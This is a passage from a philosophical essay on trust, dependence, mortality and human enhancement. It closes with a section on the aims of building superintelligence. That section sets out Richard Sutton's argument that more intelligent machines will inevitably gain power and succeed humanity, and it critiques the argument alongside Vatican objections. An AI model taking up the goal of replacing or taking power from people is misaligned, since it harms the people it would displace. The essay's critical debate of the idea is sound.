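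Baier argues that we have reason to give other people the power to hurt us, because we need their help with the things we care about most, including our health, our children and our reputation. Some of these things, such as conversation, cannot exist without other people. Anyone well placed to help us with the things we care about is also well placed to harm them. Baier quotes a remark of Hume's, slightly adapted, that it is "impossible to separate the chance of good from the risk of ill". For example, a babysitter who can comfort a crying child at midnight has to be alone in the house with him.

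We also have to let the people we trust use their own judgement. In her Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) describes a man who has told his bank to send a woman the same flowers every year on her birthday. She can count on the flowers unless the bank collapses, but she would be joking or complaining if she said she trusted him to remember her birthday, because he has made himself dependable by removing the need to think about her.

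A person who could foresee and control everything her friends did would have no need to trust them. According to ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, Baier drew the same conclusion about God in a 1992 article. Only those with limited knowledge and control can trust, so an all-knowing and all-powerful God would lack an ability that humans and animals have.

Trust requires that the other person be able to harm us, but there need not be much chance that they will. After forty years of marriage, a woman may be almost certain that her husband will not betray her, and she trusts him more than she did at the wedding.

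Trust can be rational even though it is risky. The theologian Marius Dorobantu, quoted in Cruz's *Sustaining Human Vulnerability at the Crossroads of the Sciences of the Self* (2024), says that "deep relationships are always risky". He doubts that an artificial intelligence, which he expects to base all its decisions on cold calculation, would enter into anything so risky and irrational. But a good calculation also includes what is lost by staying safe, and if friendship is a large part of living well, avoiding it is a poor choice.

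Whether trust is part of flourishing is more open to dispute. Baier thinks that believing in other people's good will is good in itself, not only for what it brings. But she also points out that trust can serve bad ends, since the members of a death squad may trust one another completely and with good reason. She admits that her lectures will not persuade loners who would rather bake their own bread than depend on anyone. She once suggested that a kind of trust might be "a supreme virtue", though *Baier's Hume* points out that she elsewhere denies intending to suggest this. The denial is wise, because trust can be necessary to a good life without ranking above everything else in it.

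### How people become independent

In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that people become independent by depending on others. Someone who bakes his own bread, for example, first had to learn how. MacIntyre complains that moral philosophers since Plato have mentioned vulnerability only in passing. Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre's Philosophy of Mercy's Clandestine Work in a Secular World* quotes a passage in which he says that the sick and disabled almost always appear in these philosophers' books as people whom others might help, and that the helpers seem to be "continuously rational, healthy, and untroubled". He warns readers not to think of the disabled as "them", because illness, injury or old age may put any of us in the same position.

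MacIntyre agrees with Aristotle that human beings flourish by using reason. To do this, he thinks, we need to become independent practical reasoners, people who can judge for themselves what is good and answer for their choices. But nobody starts out that way. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains, small children follow whatever desire they have at the moment, and their parents have to teach them that what they want may not be what is best for them. A boy who wants to stay up all night, for example, needs someone to put him to bed night after night, even when he screams.

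Adults still need others to correct them. A friend may notice that a man is being selfish or short-sighted and ask him what he thinks he is doing. To answer, he has to work out what his reasons were and explain them in a way that makes sense to her, and sometimes he finds that he can't.

If this is right, people who prize reason above love owe their ability to reason to love. But they could accept this and still rank reason first, because care might be necessary for reason only in the way that oxygen is. MacIntyre makes a stronger claim in a passage that For Work / Against Work's *Dependent Rational Animals* reproduces. He calls relationships of giving and receiving "constitutive means" to our ends, which makes them part of the good life as well as a way of reaching it, as putting is part of golf. This may be true, but his account of childhood does not prove it, because that account concerns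 only what care produces. Persuading someone who doubts that love is part of flourishing would take a different argument, such as Aristotle's observation that nobody would choose to live without friends.

MacIntyre's account is more successful against the idea that a good person needs nobody. He thinks we need two sets of virtues, one for reasoning independently and another for acknowledging that we depend on others. Bernacchio (2018) lists three of the second kind: just generosity, mercy and beneficence. Just generosity means giving people what they need without calculating the return. It is a matter of justice because we owe them this help. We seldom repay the same people who helped us. A woman who received years of care from her parents may repay most of it by caring for her children, or for a neighbour with a broken hip.

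MacIntyre borrows his definition of mercy from Aquinas, who described it as grief at another person's affliction when we regard that affliction as our own. InfoVaticana's *Who is my neighbor?* (2025) compares this to the parable of the Good Samaritan, because mercy can extend to a stranger.

Receiving help also requires virtues, including gratitude that does not feel like a burden and patience with people who help badly. Aristotle's great-souled man lacks these virtues. He is ashamed to accept favours, and Church Life Journal reports MacIntyre's complaint that such a man is happy to forget what he has received.

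But such virtues may not be enough to protect people. *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability* (2002) begins with Afghan war widows who worked in bakeries. When officials came to close one bakery, a widow asked them for poison so that she and her five children could at least die quickly. MacIntyre did not believe in natural rights, and the article argues that an ethics without them is unlikely to do much for the most vulnerable people. He could reply that the officials would have ignored the widow's rights as easily as they ignored her tears. But without rights, she could appeal only to their mercy, and they had none. If she had a right to work, then the officials wronged her, and other people had grounds to demand that they stop.

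### Persons through other persons

MacIntyre still thinks of care largely as what turns children into independent reasoners. Ubuntu, an ethical tradition from southern Africa, gives relationships a more basic role. A common ubuntu saying is that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz turned this into a theory in *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), proposing that actions are right insofar as they produce harmony and reduce discord. Harmony here means both sharing a way of life with others and caring about how their lives go. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi contrasts ubuntu with the Western idea that rationality makes someone a person, and applies the contrast to the governance of artificial intelligence.

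On this view, a brilliant man who cares about nobody is failing to become a person, not just missing one good among others. This sounds too harsh if it means that he has no rights, but it often means something closer to the everyday remark that someone has no humanity, which is a judgement about his excellence as a human being and doesn't affect his moral status.

Metz also uses relationships to explain moral status. He gives full status to beings who can both care for others in this way and receive such care, and a lower status to those who can only receive it. This does better than a test of intelligence for someone like Kittay's daughter, who is affectionate but may not reason much. It does worse for a person so badly disabled that she can only receive care. Basing moral status on relationships instead of rationality therefore changes who has a lower status, but some people still do.

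Harmony can also be a dangerous ideal for anyone whose family treats them badly. If a woman leaves a violent husband, her relatives may accuse her of breaking up the home. Metz can answer that the home was never harmonious, since harmony requires good will. But then it matters a great deal which relationships and kinds of dependence we praise.

### What love needs

In *Vulnerability*, Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) distinguish three sources of vulnerability. *Inherent* vulnerability comes with being human, because people have bodies that get ill and feelings that others can hurt. *Situational* vulnerability depends on circumstances, such as losing a job or living near a river that floods. *Pathogenic* vulnerability is a kind of situational vulnerability that comes from abuse or injustice, or from a remedy that makes matters worse.

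Inherent, situational and pathogenic vulnerability can all exist in one marriage. If a woman's husband died, she would be heartbroken, which is inherent to loving him. She would also be short of money for now because she has just had a baby and isn't earning, which is situational. If he has forbidden her to work or have a bank account, so that she couldn't leave even if he hit her, her vulnerability is also pathogenic. Loving him requires only the inherent kind. If her country had generous maternity pay and her husband let her keep her own money, she would be much safer and could love him just as much, or probably more.

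We have to ask of each vulnerability, whether inherent or situational, if the good connected with it would survive without it. Vulnerability to cancer is inherent, because we have bodies, but no friendship would suffer if a vaccine prevented the disease. Some situational vulnerability is worth choosing, as when someone moves to a country where she knows only the man she is going to marry.

Being open to harm is also different from being harmed. Mackenzie and colleagues draw a similar distinction between dispositional and occurrent vulnerability, roughly potential and actual. A wine glass is fragile even if it spends its whole life in a padded box. A father is likewise vulnerable if his daughter's death would break his heart, even if she outlives him. If her death wouldn't trouble him, he doesn't love her. But he can love her without her dying or even being in much danger. Two centuries ago,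 most parents had good reason to fear that some of their children would die young. Parents in rich countries now have far less reason to fear this, but few people would say they love their children less.

This weakens the argument's conclusion but doesn't refute it. A flourishing person must be able to suffer loss but need not actually suffer it, and the argument gives no reason to keep any danger that we can remove without removing love. The argument still counts against Epictetus, who wanted to protect people by changing what they felt. It also helps explain what was wrong with the thinker in the *Philebus* who had perfect knowledge and no feelings, since she was safe from hurt only because nothing mattered to her.

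Trust limits how safe a person can be a little more than love does. If a pill made a husband physically unable to lie, his wife would never again have to wonder where he had been, but she would also have no need to trust him to tell the truth. She can reduce her risk by marrying an honest man, but if she eliminates it by controlling him, she loses what she wanted, which was for him to be honest of his own accord.

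In *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) warn that saying "everyone is vulnerable" can make us less responsive to people in particular need. Anyone can be injured, for instance, but some people also lack access to a doctor. Labelling certain groups as vulnerable, on the other hand, encourages others to make decisions for them. Committees that exclude pregnant women from medical research to protect them, for example, leave doctors knowing less about which medicines are safe in pregnancy.

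### Who does the caring

Praise of dependence usually focuses on the person who receives care, but someone has to provide that care and may have had little choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that MacIntyre writes about mothers throughout his discussion of parenting without explaining why. He does acknowledge that networks of giving and receiving are also structures of unequal power, which people can use to dominate others. Baier says more bluntly that the history of marriage should convince anyone that trust in a good cause can coexist with the exploitation of at least half the people involved. She adds that some firms keep up a cosy family atmosphere while exploiting their workers.

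MacIntyre admires people who care for others without calculating what they are owed. But suppose a woman gives up her job to nurse her father, while her two brothers visit only at Christmas and praise her. Her brothers ought to calculate what they owe her, even though it may be a virtue in her not to calculate what her father owes her.

Baier suggests a useful test for such arrangements, that proper trust should survive both sides becoming conscious of it. If the sister thought about what she and her brothers had each done that year, she might still be glad to look after her father, but she would probably stop trusting them to do their share.

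This objection does not refute the argument from love, since the sister's love for her father is part of what makes the arrangement so easy to exploit. But the argument cannot be used to defend the way families and countries now divide up care, because a good life may include depending on others without one person having to do all the work.

### Making the best of it

The whole argument may also be a rationalization, because people cannot avoid being vulnerable and often find something to admire in what they cannot avoid. If human beings had never suffered illness or betrayal, probably no one would have proposed introducing them.

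People do, however, have a choice about whether to love, knowing that grief might come with it. A widow knows what it is like to lose a husband, and many widows marry again. People whose dog has died often get another within a year, even if they swore they would never go through that again. This is not conclusive, because some of them may simply be lonely, and other widows decide not to remarry. Still, it is better evidence than praise from people who have no alternative. Those who remarry are real people, unlike Odysseus, and like Mill's judges they have experience of what they are choosing.

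The suspicion is harder to dismiss when people praise physical dependence. An old man who needs his daughter's help to wash may say, perhaps truthfully, that it has taught him patience and brought them closer. But if a doctor offered him his strength back, he would almost certainly take it, just as the firefighter would take the quiet night. He would lose an occasion for patience, which is a small loss, and he could still see his daughter and stay close to her.

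## Whether death and other limits make life better

If a doctor could also offer the old man fifty more years of good health, he would probably take them too. Some philosophers think he would be right to want them but wrong to want to live forever, because a human life needs an end. People also suspect that we would lose something without other limits, for example if we never grew old or could learn Greek in an afternoon.

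Limits may be *necessary* for a good life, as a finishing line is for a race. They may *sometimes contribute* to one, as a deadline helps some people finish a book. Or good lives may *happen to contain* them, as every good life so far has probably included colds. We can't tell which is true of death by looking at good lives, because they have all ended or will end. Anyone who thinks death is necessary for a good life, rather than incidental to it, needs some other argument.

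### The woman who was 342

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), which takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, a sixteenth-century court physician tried out an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. She is 342, has been about forty-two for three hundred years, and is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She says that singing and silence are the same in the end, and she refuses another dose and dies.

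Williams thought she had run out of what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. A woman's wish to see her grandchildren grow up may be one. A conditional desire, by contrast, depends on the assumption that one will be alive. A man who would rather be dead may still want his toothache treated in the meantime. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies sets out the argument in two premises: a life is worth living only if the person has categorical desires, and an immortal would exhaust hers.

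Williams argued that acquiring new ones would not help her. If her character stays much the same, everything that could interest a person of that character will eventually have happened to her, and her life will become tedious. If her character changes so much that she cares about things that mean nothing to her now, it is unclear whether she now has any reason to want that future life. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) explains that Williams thought neither outcome desirable, so he concluded that no immortal life could be desirable for beings like us.

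John Martin Fischer disputed Williams's claim about tedium in 1994. As Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises his reply, Williams seems to assume that every pleasure eventually exhausts itself. Some pleasures do. For example, a man who climbs a mountain only to prove that he can may not want to climb it again. But other pleasures are repeatable if we space them out, and Fischer saw no reason why they should ever stop being worth having.

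*Immortality and Boredom* (Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer 2014) gives food, music, sex, prayer and meditation as examples. It also quotes Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. Water is a poor example, because people want it when they are thirsty, and few would choose to go on living in order to drink it. The desire for water is conditional, and Williams's argument is not about conditional desires.

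Music is a better test. Someone who heard a different Haydn symphony every week would get through all 104 in two years, and in ten thousand years she would hear each one five thousand times. She might well be tired of them by then. If they still sounded fresh because she had forgotten the earlier performances, Williams could ask how much of her earlier self was left. But new composers would have written more music in the meantime. Other people would also keep writing books, and new diseases would keep appearing for her to cure. Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer suggest that people who expect boredom instead imagine an immortal's projects as a library with a fixed number of books, which she must eventually finish. They also point out that it would be odd to say one has had many friends and has now got everything there is to get out of friendship.

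These replies make it hard to believe Williams's claim that everyone would become bored, but they don't show that no one would. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) proposes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. Gorman argues that even the best version of Williams's argument supports only the weaker conclusion that, although a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

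Immortality is a bad bet if nobody can end it, but doctors are unlikely to offer that kind. Elina could stop taking the elixir, and she did. Someone who took a drug that prevented ageing would also be free to die later, so they would be risking much less than if they could never die.

IEET reports Samuel Scheffler's further objection that Williams's examples are not really about immortality. If a person with a settled character runs out of interests after three hundred years, that is too long a life for her, whether or not she would have lived forever. Someone with few interests might run out at fifty. This seems right, and it makes the argument a warning about outliving one's interests.

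Like Williams, Walter Glannon worried about change, and argued that nobody should want to live for two hundred years because memories and plans could not connect a person's life over that long. Bostrom (2008) replies in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that children already change this much. A man of forty remembers almost nothing of being two, and at two he had no plans for his forties, but growing up was still good for him.

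The comparison is fair as long as the changes are like growing up. A small child has few settled commitments to lose, but a woman of forty who learned that in two centuries she would feel nothing for her children might reasonably dread it, even if she would be content by then. People can change, though, without becoming unrecognisable. Many people of eighty have interests they did not have at thirty and still love the same people.

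### Valuing things when time is short

Scheffler's argument that death is necessary does not depend on boredom. In *Death and the Afterlife* he argues that we could not value things as we now do if we were immortal. As *Reconstructing Scheffler's Afterlife* explains, he thinks death is essential to living a meaningful life in stages. We expect different things of a girl of seven, a woman of thirty and a woman of seventy, and judge how each is doing accordingly. A life of no particular length would not have such stages.

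Scheffler also points out that many of our values concern danger. We value health, safety and security because we might lose them, and it isn't clear what they would mean to someone who couldn't die. Finally, he thinks valuing depends on time being scarce. John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this with what Rawls said about justice. Rawls said justice arises where goods are moderately scarce, because nobody would need rules for sharing if there were plenty of everything, and no rules would help if there were far too little. Scheffler thinks value similarly arises where people have some time but not too much, because they then have to decide what matters to them.

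Todd May, whom Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer quote, would have liked to be a novelist and wrote a couple of manuscripts, but he became a philosopher and could not be both. If he were immortal, he could be one and then the other. He would be free of a painful kind of regret, but he thinks less would be at stake in his life. One could equally take his example as an excellent reason to want more time, since it would be strange to tell someone who longs to write novels that he is better off without the years to write them.

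Niko Kolodny, who replied to Scheffler in the same book, doubted that immortality would take away everything that valuing needs. Immortals could still have limited opportunities and something to lose. A father who will live forever has only one chance to see his daughter's first steps. If he spends her wedding day at a conference, he can't make up for it later, however long he lives. He may also offend a friend who never speaks to him again, which is worse if they both live forever. So even if valuing requires scarcity, it does not obviously require death.

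Scheffler's argument also gives little guidance about *when* people should die. Somebody who lived eight hundred years would still have to choose what to do with them, and would still pass through stages of life, though longer ones than ours. If Scheffler is right, a good life must be finite, but that is no reason to be content with eighty years. He also doesn't think we should welcome death when it comes. His *Fear, Death, and Confidence* argues that fearing death is reasonable, but that we need to die to keep our confidence in the value of what we do. He thinks this confidence depends far more on other people surviving us than on our own survival.

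Nussbaum once argued similarly, in an essay on the Roman poet Lucretius, that courage, love and other human goods get much of their value from the fact that we die. The Greek gods could not risk their lives in battle, and their love affairs seem rather frivolous beside those of mortals. She later withdrew the argument in "The Damage of Death", because she had come to think that a being who could not die might still have to struggle and suffer, and so might still have many of the goods she had connected with death.

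Her revision seems right. An immortal who could feel pain would need courage to go into a burning house for a neighbour's dog. If love requires only that a person can suffer loss, immortals can love too, since they can lose each other without anyone dying. If Odysseus and Penelope were both immortal, for example, they could still be separated, and he could miss her for a thousand years.

A thought experiment by Larry Temkin, which Gilbert Meilaender quotes in Commonweal, supports Scheffler's point about stages. A grandmother of sixty, a mother of thirty-five and a daughter of nine differ enormously in body, mind and experience. If they were 10,060, 10,035 and 10,009, those differences would hardly matter. The grandmother would be about half of one per cent older than her granddaughter, whereas now she is almost seven times as old.

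Meilaender thinks the wish to escape the body's short life threatens to make nonsense of human life, which has a beginning, a middle and an end. Much longer lives would certainly change families, since a grandmother with ten thousand years of experience could not pass it on to a grandchild with nearly as much. But the gap in experience between generations already narrows in ordinary families. A woman of ninety and her daughter of sixty-five often have more in common than they did when the daughter was nine, and they may like each other better for it.

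A more serious problem is that a world in which nobody died could allow very few births, unless it could keep finding room and food for more people. Almost everyone would live among people thousands of years old, and most of us would miss children. This supports the claim that death contributes to human life by making room for them. But it doesn't show that dying is good for the person who dies. An old man could reasonably be glad there are children and still want another fifty years.

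### Bostrom's valley

Bostrom argues the opposite. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. The capacities he considers are staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating music and jokes), and enjoying life and responding to it with suitable feelings. He claims that some ways of being posthuman would be very good, and that most people could benefit from becoming posthuman in one of them. He leaves aside whether this is possible, what it would cost and how it would affect society.

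Part of Bostrom's evidence is that people already want more of these capacities. They buy cars with air bags, go to the doctor and drink coffee to stay alert. In one survey he cites, only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But when asked later whether living that long would be worth eating carefully, exercising, and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress, 64% said yes. He suspects that an idle question like the first prompts people to sound as if they have come to terms with death.

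He thinks old people are better judges than young people of whether life in old age is worth continuing. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged between 80 and 98, 40.8% would not give up any of their remaining time to be in excellent health. The people who answered on the patients' behalf thought they would be more willing to make this trade than they were. This is good evidence that life at ninety can be worth living, and a reason to distrust a thirty-year-old who says that eighty years is plenty. It is weaker evidence about life at 170, because nobody has lived that long and the patients, like Mill's judges, can only compare what they know.

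Bostrom compares humans to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. One day a sage climbs the mountain and sees plains, lakes, forests and the sea. He says it is reasonable to expect valuable things in so vast a country. Similarly, Bostrom thinks posthumans could live in far more ways than humans can, and that it would be surprising if the human ways already included all the best ones.

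A wider range of possible lives probably includes more bad ones as well. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched, so he can say that people should explore the possibilities carefully. A harder objection to answer is that what is good for us depends on the kind of creature we are. Bostrom considers the example of a clover turning into a rhododendron, which would not be good for the clover, perhaps because the clover would no longer exist. He answers that people could keep their memories, projects and many of their relationships as their capacities grew.

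Bostrom's own description of the early stages of becoming posthuman suggests that some friendships may suffer. The person feels stronger, concentrates better, gets more out of Proust and feels a deeper affection for those he loves. He may also stop spending his weekends in the pub talking about football with his old friends, and find new ones who can discuss things that now seem more significant to him. Bostrom presents this as an improvement, and perhaps it is. But if friendship is part of a good life, losing the old friends is a loss, and it comes from the same gain in intelligence that helps him appreciate Proust. The loss would be smaller if his friends could take the treatment too.

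The New Atlantis has a different objection to Bostrom, based on Kolnai's account of dignity. On this view, dignity appears in how people come to terms with things they did not choose, and being able to endure what one gets matters more than getting what one likes. Beings who could remake themselves and their world at will would have nothing to endure, and so no occasion for dignity. At best they might stage "dignity games", much as people who no longer need to be strong take up sport.

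This would be a problem for a being with no limits at all, but a posthuman who lived to five hundred in perfect health could still fall in love with someone who didn't care for him, and would have to put up with it. Even where a limit does bring out dignity, we don't usually think this justifies keeping the limit. A man may bear blindness with great dignity, but nobody would withhold an operation to restore his sight for that reason.

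### The reversal test

Some people who dislike the idea of longer lives or greater intelligence may simply prefer what they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) illustrates how strong this preference can be with a study of Californian electricity customers. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other, and researchers offered both the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable one. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

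Bostrom and Ord propose a way of detecting this bias when somebody objects to changing a trait:

1. She says that having more of the trait would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether having less of it would make things better.
3. If she says that this would be worse too, she believes that the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. Ask her to explain why.
4. If she has no good explanation, we have reason to suspect that she prefers the present amount because it is the present amount.

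The test relies on the idea that if a trait can have many levels, only a few are likely to be better than the levels on either side. It would be a surprising coincidence if we happened to be at one of those few.

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, worried in a report that much longer lives might be worth less. It recognized that this raised the question of whether people already lived too long, since life expectancy in the United States had risen by thirty years in a century. The council said that it would not want to reverse the increase, but also that it did not consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it then dropped the subject. If a life of eighty years is better than one of either seventy or ninety, that needs an explanation.

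Critics of raising intelligence have worried that cleverer people would get bored more quickly, compete harder or invent more dangerous weapons. But hardly anyone thinks we should become slightly less intelligent to be less bored, so the critics have to explain why our present level of intelligence is best.

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways of answering. One is that evolution has already found the best level, as it may have done for the size of the heart in proportion to the body. But evolution favours whatever helps animals to reproduce, which may not make them happy, and it shaped us for conditions that no longer exist, such as the scarcity of food that made a taste for sugar useful. Another answer is that the change would be too expensive. This is a good reason not to make everyone four inches taller, since we would need new clothes and buildings and gain little, but it is a weaker reason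 not to make everyone cleverer, because we would pay to rewrite the school curriculum once and benefit permanently.

A critic may also object that greater intelligence could have unexpected bad results. Bostrom and Ord reply that unexpected results can also be good. If a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had debated whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, it could not have foreseen music, novels or science. It could not have foreseen nuclear weapons either. Another critic may hold that we have a duty to benefit people who will exist anyway, but not to create people with better lives. But most people who hold this view still think it would be wrong to choose to have less intelligent children, and their reason may also favour having more intelligent ones.

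Bostrom and Ord add the Double Reversal Test. Suppose that a poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and surely people should take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear. If nobody does anything, everyone will become cleverer than people were before the accident. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. People would have ended up equally clever by taking the treatment with no poison in the water, so taking it then would apparently have been good too.

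This argument is hard to answer convincingly when the change is small, but Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that their test gives a less definite verdict on large changes. Suppose that a life gets better as it gets longer, up to 200 years, and then gets worse. A woman who expects to live to 80 would gain from ten more years and lose if she died at 40, but she might also lose if she lived to 1,000. She can reject both 40 years and 1,000 without claiming that 80 is best. Her claim is that the best length lies somewhere between 40 and 1,000, which would be no coincidence. Williams and Scheffler can answer the test in the same way, because their arguments don't imply that our present lifespan is the right one.

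The philosopher Nicholas Agar extends this answer to intelligence by distinguishing moderate from radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement improves people's abilities to levels within or close to what human beings can already reach, while radical enhancement takes them far beyond. Agar accepts that moderate enhancement can be good for us, but he argues that radical enhancement would threaten experiences and relationships that give our lives much of their value. A woman who became somewhat better at mathematics could still enjoy teaching her son fractions, but if her mind were as far above his as his is above a hamster's, it is hard to imagine what they would talk about.

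In a possible reply, Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a treatment and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than today. They ask whether people should refuse the treatment or keep the poison at any point. It may be impossible to name one, but this doesn't show that every step is an improvement. A man eating a box of chocolates may be unable to say which one was too many. Agar has a similar difficulty, though, because he can't say exactly where moderate enhancement ends.

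Even if more intelligence would be good for us, that doesn't make it the supreme good. Few people think we would be better off with slightly worse friendships, so anyone who objected to slightly better ones would also have to explain why. The test gives the same result for both goods, so it doesn't help the man with the old friends in the pub, who has to choose between them.

### Students who thought their time was short

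Some experimental evidence suggests that people enjoy a thing more when they think it is about to end. In 2008, the psychologist Jaime Kurtz published a study of university students about six weeks from graduating. She led some to think of graduation as very close and others to think of it as a long way off, and had them write about their time at university. Over two weeks, those who thought of it as close became happier than the others and took part in more university activities.

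In 2018 Kristin Layous, Kurtz and two colleagues reported a longer experiment. They randomly assigned 69 students to try to live for a month as if it were their last in the city, and another 70 to record what they did each day. They measured well-being by combining life satisfaction with positive and negative emotions, and measured it again two weeks after the month ended. Well-being rose in the first group compared with the second, apparently because those students felt closer to other people, more capable and more in control of what they did. Some of the benefit may have come from having a more interesting task than keeping a diary.

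The researchers in both studies varied how much people thought about an ending, but not how much time they had. Kurtz's students were all about equally far from graduating, and most of Layous's were presumably going to stay where they were. The studies therefore support the claim that thinking about a limit sometimes helps people enjoy what they have. They can't show that mortality makes life better, because all the participants were mortal and the endings they thought about were ones they expected to survive. An immortal who was leaving town in a month might benefit just as much from the same exercise.

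## What follows for the aim of building superintelligence

Some companies hope to build a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. People want one for three different reasons: it would bring other goods, such as cures for diseases; more intelligence is better in itself; and more capable minds ought to succeed us. These reasons are easy to confuse, but someone can accept the first without accepting the others. A man can want a brilliant surgeon to operate on him without thinking that her brilliance makes her life better than his or that she ought to take his place.

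### Cures and the prize

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sets out the hope for cures in detail. He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at ten to a hundred times human speed and runs in millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He hopes it will improve physical and mental health, reduce poverty, support peace and good government, and leave people with meaningful lives. People wanted these things long before computers existed, so he is treating intelligence as a means. He also thinks it is dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms".

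Sam Altman of OpenAI has made larger promises. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, quotes his 2024 prediction that such systems would fix the climate, establish a space colony and discover all of physics. In 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, still expected AI's biggest humanitarian benefits to come from medicine. He also reported that by June of that year AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line. He sells such models, so he has an interest in making them sound impressive, but he is also well placed to know what they can do.

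Hardly anybody says outright that more intelligence is better in itself. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on programs that learn from rewards, comes close. Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) reports that he told his audience "the prize" is to understand intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings of greater intelligence. He said that this would change the goals we set. If so, he can't want it only because it would serve the goals we have now. According to NUS News, he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades but thinks the outcome would be an "unalloyed good".

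### Sutton on succession

Sutton also holds that machines, or humans whom machines have enhanced, will take over from us. In an interview with Patel in 2025 he gave four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people disagree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
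4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. The first is less decisive than it looks, since countries that agreed about very little still eradicated smallpox together. Sutton could reply that nobody wanted to keep smallpox, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence would fear a rival that hadn't. The last step doesn't describe human politics very well, because physicists rarely hold political power. It is more plausible when the difference in intelligence is very large, as it is between people and chimpanzees, since people decide where chimpanzees may live.

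But something can be inevitable and still be bad. In the abstract of a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) suggested that we can see AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach, and that if so we should welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Courage is a sensible response to anything we can't prevent, such as old age, but pride is sensible only if the thing is good, and inevitability doesn't show that it is.

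Sutton told Patel that some successions would be better than others, and he gave separate reasons for thinking positively about the change. One is that human beings have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building a mind would be a great success. This reason is attractive, and Aristotle might have liked it, but it supports valuing our understanding of intelligence. We would still have that understanding if we worked out how minds function and then built nothing that could replace us.

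Sutton also asked people to take the point of view of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now making designed things that can themselves design. Animals and people can reproduce without understanding how their intelligence works, he said, but we would understand the minds we designed and could therefore change them. Today's systems don't fit this description well. Engelsberg Ideas' *What the Vatican gets right, and wrong, about AI* notes that a Vatican theological commission described AI in March 2026 as something people increasingly foster rather than consciously design. Patel, too, worried about giving power to "entities we don't fully understand". Even if Sutton is right about the order of events, a later stage isn't necessarily a better one, since the burning out of most stars will also be a later stage.

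Sutton thinks we can choose to regard such machines as our offspring and celebrate their achievements. Patel answered that the Nazis were human, and that we would be horrified to learn that our descendants would be like them. A parent may be delighted when her daughter becomes a better mathematician than she is, but she also cares whether her daughter is kind and happy. If the machines felt nothing, the succession would not have gone well for anyone, and the machines would be like the knower in the *Philebus*, whose perfect memory did her no good.

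Sutton warned against feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first". He is partly right, since arriving first may not be enough to establish a right. But an old woman who has lived in a house for sixty years doesn't lose her claim to it because a more intelligent family wants to move in, and she would be right to ask what would happen to her if they did.

Sutton thought that humanity's record was poor enough for us to be open to change. Patel replied that a Russian tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was on offer. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. It is difficult to see how a succession could be voluntary for most people, since Sutton observed that most people have little influence over what governments do.

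### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) opposes both the idea that intelligence is the highest thing in us and the idea that something more intelligent should take our place. An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. Leo signed this one on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after an earlier Pope Leo issued a famous encyclical on labour and capital. The argument that matters here falls between paragraphs 107 and 126 and runs roughly as follows:

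1. A human being has several dimensions, including intelligence, affection, will and relationships with others.
2. It is a mistake to make any one dimension absolute.
3. When people make intelligence absolute, it crowds out the rest.
4. Human limits are not simply defects, since people flourish "not despite limitations, but often through them".
5. So humanity must never be replaced or surpassed. People can rise above themselves, but they do it through love and God's grace, not through technology.

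*Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, helps to explain what Leo means by intelligence. It distinguishes a functional sense of the word, in which a system is intelligent if it produces the right responses, from a fuller sense that covers the whole person. A craftsman who can see a form in a block of wood has intelligence in the fuller sense, as does a friend who knows the right thing to say. This fuller intelligence includes an "essential contemplative dimension" and delight in what is true and beautiful. The document borrows a distinction from Aquinas between *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. The Catholic objection is therefore compatible with valuing thought, though the document ranks caring for one another above knowing many things and quotes St Paul's remark that someone who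 understands all mysteries but has no love is nothing.

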